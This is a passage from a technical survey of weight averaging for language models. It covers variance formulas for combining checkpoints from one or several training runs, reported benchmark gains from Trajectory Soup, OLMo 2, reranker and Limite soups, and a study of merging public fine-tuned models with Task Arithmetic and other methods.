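$$B(K) + \frac{V_{\text{intra}}}{N\,K_{\text{eff}}} + \frac{V_{\text{inter}}}{N}.$$

Here $B(K)$ is the bias and $K_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of checkpoints per run. If every pair of checkpoints in a run has correlation $\rho$ in its jitter, $K_{\text{eff}} = K/(1+(K-1)\rho)$, as in the variance formula for predictions. Set both variances to 1 and ignore the bias:

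| Runs | Checkpoints per run | Within-run part | Between-run part | Excess loss | Excess loss if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Averaging five checkpoints from one run leaves three times as much excess loss as averaging one checkpoint from each of five runs. Adding more checkpoints from the same run cannot bring the total below 1.

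The runs may not be fully independent. If their offsets have a correlation of 0.5, the between-run part for five runs is 0.6 instead of 0.2, and the total in the last row rises from 0.24 to 0.64. Neither kind of averaging removes errors that all branches inherit from the pretrained model, because those errors are part of the bias.

Unlike DiWA's four-term decomposition, this formula has no separate term for the distance between checkpoints, because it assumes the loss is bowl-shaped. In such a bowl, the averaged model's loss is never higher than the mean loss of its members, so the formula cannot predict a loss barrier.

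### Why extra checkpoints eventually hurt

The best checkpoints of a run enter the average first, so each further one is a weaker candidate. It reduces the jitter but can also pull the mean away from the bottom of the bowl. Huang and colleagues illustrate this by letting the bias grow by $\gamma(K-1)^2$. With uncorrelated jitter, the best $K$ then satisfies

$$2\gamma K^2(K-1) = \frac{V_{\text{intra}}}{N}.$$

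For $\gamma = 0.01$ and $V_{\text{intra}} = 1$, the added bias and the within-run part sum to the following amounts:

| Checkpoints per run | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

The best number of checkpoints to average from each run is four with one run and three with five runs. Averaging across runs already removes most of the jitter, so extra checkpoints help less but add the same bias. With five runs, averaging five checkpoints from each is no better than averaging one.

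The quadratic growth of the bias is only an assumption, but the experiments followed the same pattern. Soups did best with roughly 10 to 16 checkpoints in total, or two to three per branch with five branches. With three branches, averaging the best four checkpoints from each gave an accuracy of 68.96%, compared with 68.60% for averaging all the checkpoints. Weighting checkpoints by rank instead of equally did not help.

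### Gains at equal compute

The main experiment used branches 1 to 3. In the equal-compute comparison, each branch trained on a third of the single run's tokens. In the other, all three ran to full length. The researchers then gave the resulting models the same supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and tested them on 16 further benchmarks. They also repeated the mid-training comparison with a 2-billion-parameter model, using two branches that differed only in data order.

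| Method | Total training | 7.9B model | 7.9B model, fine-tuned | 2B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best average from a single run | one run | 68.55% | 61.11% | 49.55% |
| Final checkpoints of the branches | one run | 68.43% | 61.05% | not tested |
| Trajectory Soup | one run | 68.72% | 61.39% | 49.64% |
| Final checkpoints of the branches | all runs at full length | 68.67% | 61.23% | not tested |
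| Trajectory Soup | all runs at full length | 68.96% | 61.52% | 50.07% |

At equal compute, Trajectory Soup gained 0.17 points on the larger model, 0.28 after fine-tuning and 0.09 on the smaller model. Full-length branches raised the gains to between 0.4 and 0.5 points but required two or three times as much training.

These gains are small compared with the effect of averaging checkpoints within a run. The fitted curve for unaveraged checkpoints reaches 66.9% at 600 billion tokens, about 1.6 points below the averaged model from a single run. The constant learning rate probably makes that difference larger than it would be in a run that ends with a low rate.

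The equal-compute gains are also no larger than the differences between branches. The three single runs averaged between 68.34% and 68.55% before fine-tuning and between 60.67% and 61.11% after it. Trajectory Soup beat the best of them both times, which is a stricter test than beating their mean, but without repeated experiments we cannot tell how much of a 0.17-point gain is due to chance. After fine-tuning, the equal-compute soup was 1.1 points better at mathematics and 1.8 better at code, but 0.7 worse on knowledge.

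The choice of checkpoints mattered at least as much as the number of branches. Averaging the last four checkpoints of each full-length branch, instead of the best four, gave 68.35%, which was lower than the best single-run average. Huang and colleagues used validation accuracy to rank the checkpoints and to choose $K$ and $N$. They acknowledge that this measure is not fully independent of the scores they report, so some of the benefit from selection may not carry over to new tests.

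The advantage of using several branches does not come from having a larger pool of candidates. In one comparison, the researchers drew 12 checkpoints either from a single run saved twice as often or from two runs, six from each. The two-run average performed better at every length tested, but it took twice as much training.

With full-length branches, the best accuracy was 68.79% for two branches, 68.96% for three, 69.03% for four and 69.08% for five. These gains of 0.17, 0.07 and 0.05 points shrink much as $V_{\text{inter}}/N$ does. If $V_{\text{inter}}$ corresponded to one point of accuracy, the formula would give gains of 0.17, 0.08 and 0.05 points. The match is only suggestive, because the theory describes loss rather than accuracy. The same formula would also predict a gain of at least half a point from the second branch, but the actual gain over the best single-run average was 0.24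 points.

Pairs of branches with less similar directions gained more from averaging, with a correlation of −0.80. Huang and colleagues propose using the directions to choose which branches to merge. The correlation comes from ten pairs of only five branches, so the pairs are not independent observations. Huang and colleagues also measured the gain against the mean performance of the two branches, so a larger gain does not guarantee a better model, as with the angles in the original soup experiments.

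### Soups of nearly identical runs

AI2 averages across runs too. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes tests with six mixes of mid-training data. For each mix, the developers trained three copies with different data orders, and the average of the three matched or beat each individual copy. They built the released 7-billion-parameter model this way. For the 13- and 32-billion-parameter models, they averaged three runs of 100 billion tokens and one of 300 billion, which worked better than averaging only the three shorter runs. A low final learning rate reduces the jitter within each run but does not remove the differences between runs.

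Other recent soups gained much less. Khan and colleagues' four-seed soup brought no measurable improvement. They also averaged four specialist versions of their decision model, each trained on the common data plus examples for one extra skill, such as ignoring misleading instructions. This average beat the ordinary fine-tuned model by 1.7 points on general questions (95% interval 0.3 to 3.4). Two models trained on all the specialists' data together gained only 0.3 and 0.9 points, so the extra data may not explain the whole improvement, but the intervals overlap too much to be sure. The average kept only 52% of the specialists' gains in their own skills, while joint training kept all of them.

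Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026), in *Project Greenhouse*, averaged four versions of a reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance. Three of the four came from training runs that used the same random seed and differed only in details such as the hardware or how the computer grouped examples. The researchers measured performance with nDCG@10, which is 1 when the first ten results are in the best possible order. The averaged model beat its members' mean score by 0.001 on one group of tests and by 0.003 on another, while the standard deviation between runs was 0.001 on both. The researchers call these gains close to the noise. We would expect such small gains if the four runs made nearly the same errors.

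A third soup did much better. In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model mainly on mathematics. They then trained the finished base model further in three separate runs on about 6 billion tokens of their best data, with different data orders and learning rates. Many of these texts contained worked reasoning. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with and without a prompt marker that starts a passage of reasoning.

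| Model | Without reasoning marker | With reasoning marker |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 61.8% | 59.2% |
| Run A | 67.4% | 73.0% |
| Run B | 66.2% | 74.6% |
| Run C | 64.0% | 71.6% |
| Average of the three | 68.4% | 80.2% |

The soup solved 28 more problems than the best run with the marker, but only five more without it. The gain of 28 is hard to attribute to chance. One possible reason for it is that small errors add up over a long solution. If each step in a 30-step solution is right 99% of the time, the whole solution is right 74% of the time, compared with 81% if each step is right 99.3% of the time. Prignano and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they changed data order and learning rate together, so we cannot tell which difference mattered.

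They used averaging again after a period of reinforcement learning, when they fine-tuned the model briefly on new material and averaged the weights from before and after this fine-tuning. As in WiSE-FT, the aim was to gain new abilities without losing old ones.

### Merging public checkpoints

The branches and seeds described above were all trained for the same goal, but public collections also contain many models that different people fine-tuned from one base model for unrelated purposes. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested whether merging such models can improve them. It used four Llama and Qwen base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and 12 public fine-tuned versions of each. It merged random groups of 2 to 12 versions with six methods and measured mean accuracy on 16 standard benchmarks.

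Only the simplest method, Task Arithmetic, gave reliable gains. It adds the weight changes $\Delta_i$ of the fine-tuned models to the base weights:

$$\theta_0 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i.$$

Setting $\lambda = 1/n$ would give the plain weight average, but Hitit and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1. The table gives the results across the four base models, taken from *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*.

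| Models merged | Share that beat the base model | Mean change from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merging) | 25% | −1.11 points |
| 2 | 49% | −0.02 |
| 4 | 88% | +0.50 |
| 6 | 100% | +0.74 |
| 12 | 100% | +1.02 |

Most of the individual fine-tuned models were worse than their base model on these general tests, but merging all 12 gave a better model than the base in every family. The individual models must therefore contain some useful changes that survive merging, while many of the harmful ones cancel out or matter less. The final gain is only about one point.

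Hitit and colleagues' table does not support their further conclusion that merging usually beats the best single version, because it lists between 2 and 9 of the 12 versions of each base model as more accurate than the one they treat as the best. Their comparison with the base model does not depend on which version is treated as the best.

Model Stock gained only 0.13 points with 12 models. It stays close to the base model when the angles between weight changes are wide. For example, if the mean cosine between the 12 changes were 0.01, the 12 models together would make up 11% of the merged model and the base model 89%. TIES, which drops small changes and those that conflict in sign, also gained 0.13 points. Two methods that moved the weights much further from the base model lowered accuracy.

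### Tests on changed data

Nearly all these gains are on ordinary benchmarks, which do not isolate the effect of a distribution shift. Huang and colleagues' theory also concerns loss on a fixed validation distribution. Their test after fine-tuning shows that some of the advantage survives further training, but it does not measure robustness. One of their benchmarks, GSM-Plus, does test whether a model can still solve school mathematics problems after they are altered, but the published tables include its result only in the mathematics average.

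In a more direct test, averaging reranker checkpoints helped no more under distribution shift than on familiar material. Four of the collections that Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues used, including news articles and COVID-19 research, were unlike the fine-tuning data. The soup scored 0.000 to 0.003 above the mean of its members on these four, and 0.002 to 0.007 above it on the three other collections in the same group.

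Khan and colleagues found no clear benefit either. On questions in other languages, the four-seed soup was 75.2% accurate, and its members averaged 74.7%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.9 to 2.9 points, so the test could have missed a moderate gain or loss. The training data contained some non-English text, which makes this a mild shift. On public benchmark questions and on customer messages that mixed languages, the average of the four specialists stayed within 2.6 points of the ordinary fine-tuned model.

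The Limite soup was sensitive to prompt format. In a separate evaluation, Prignano and colleagues gave the models example solutions in the style of MATH-500 before asking questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without the reasoning marker, the base model answered 80.5% correctly and the soup 63.5%. They suspect that the examples suited GSM8K poorly and that the soup was more sensitive to the mismatch. Because they compared only the soup and the base model, the drop may come from the additional training rather than averaging.
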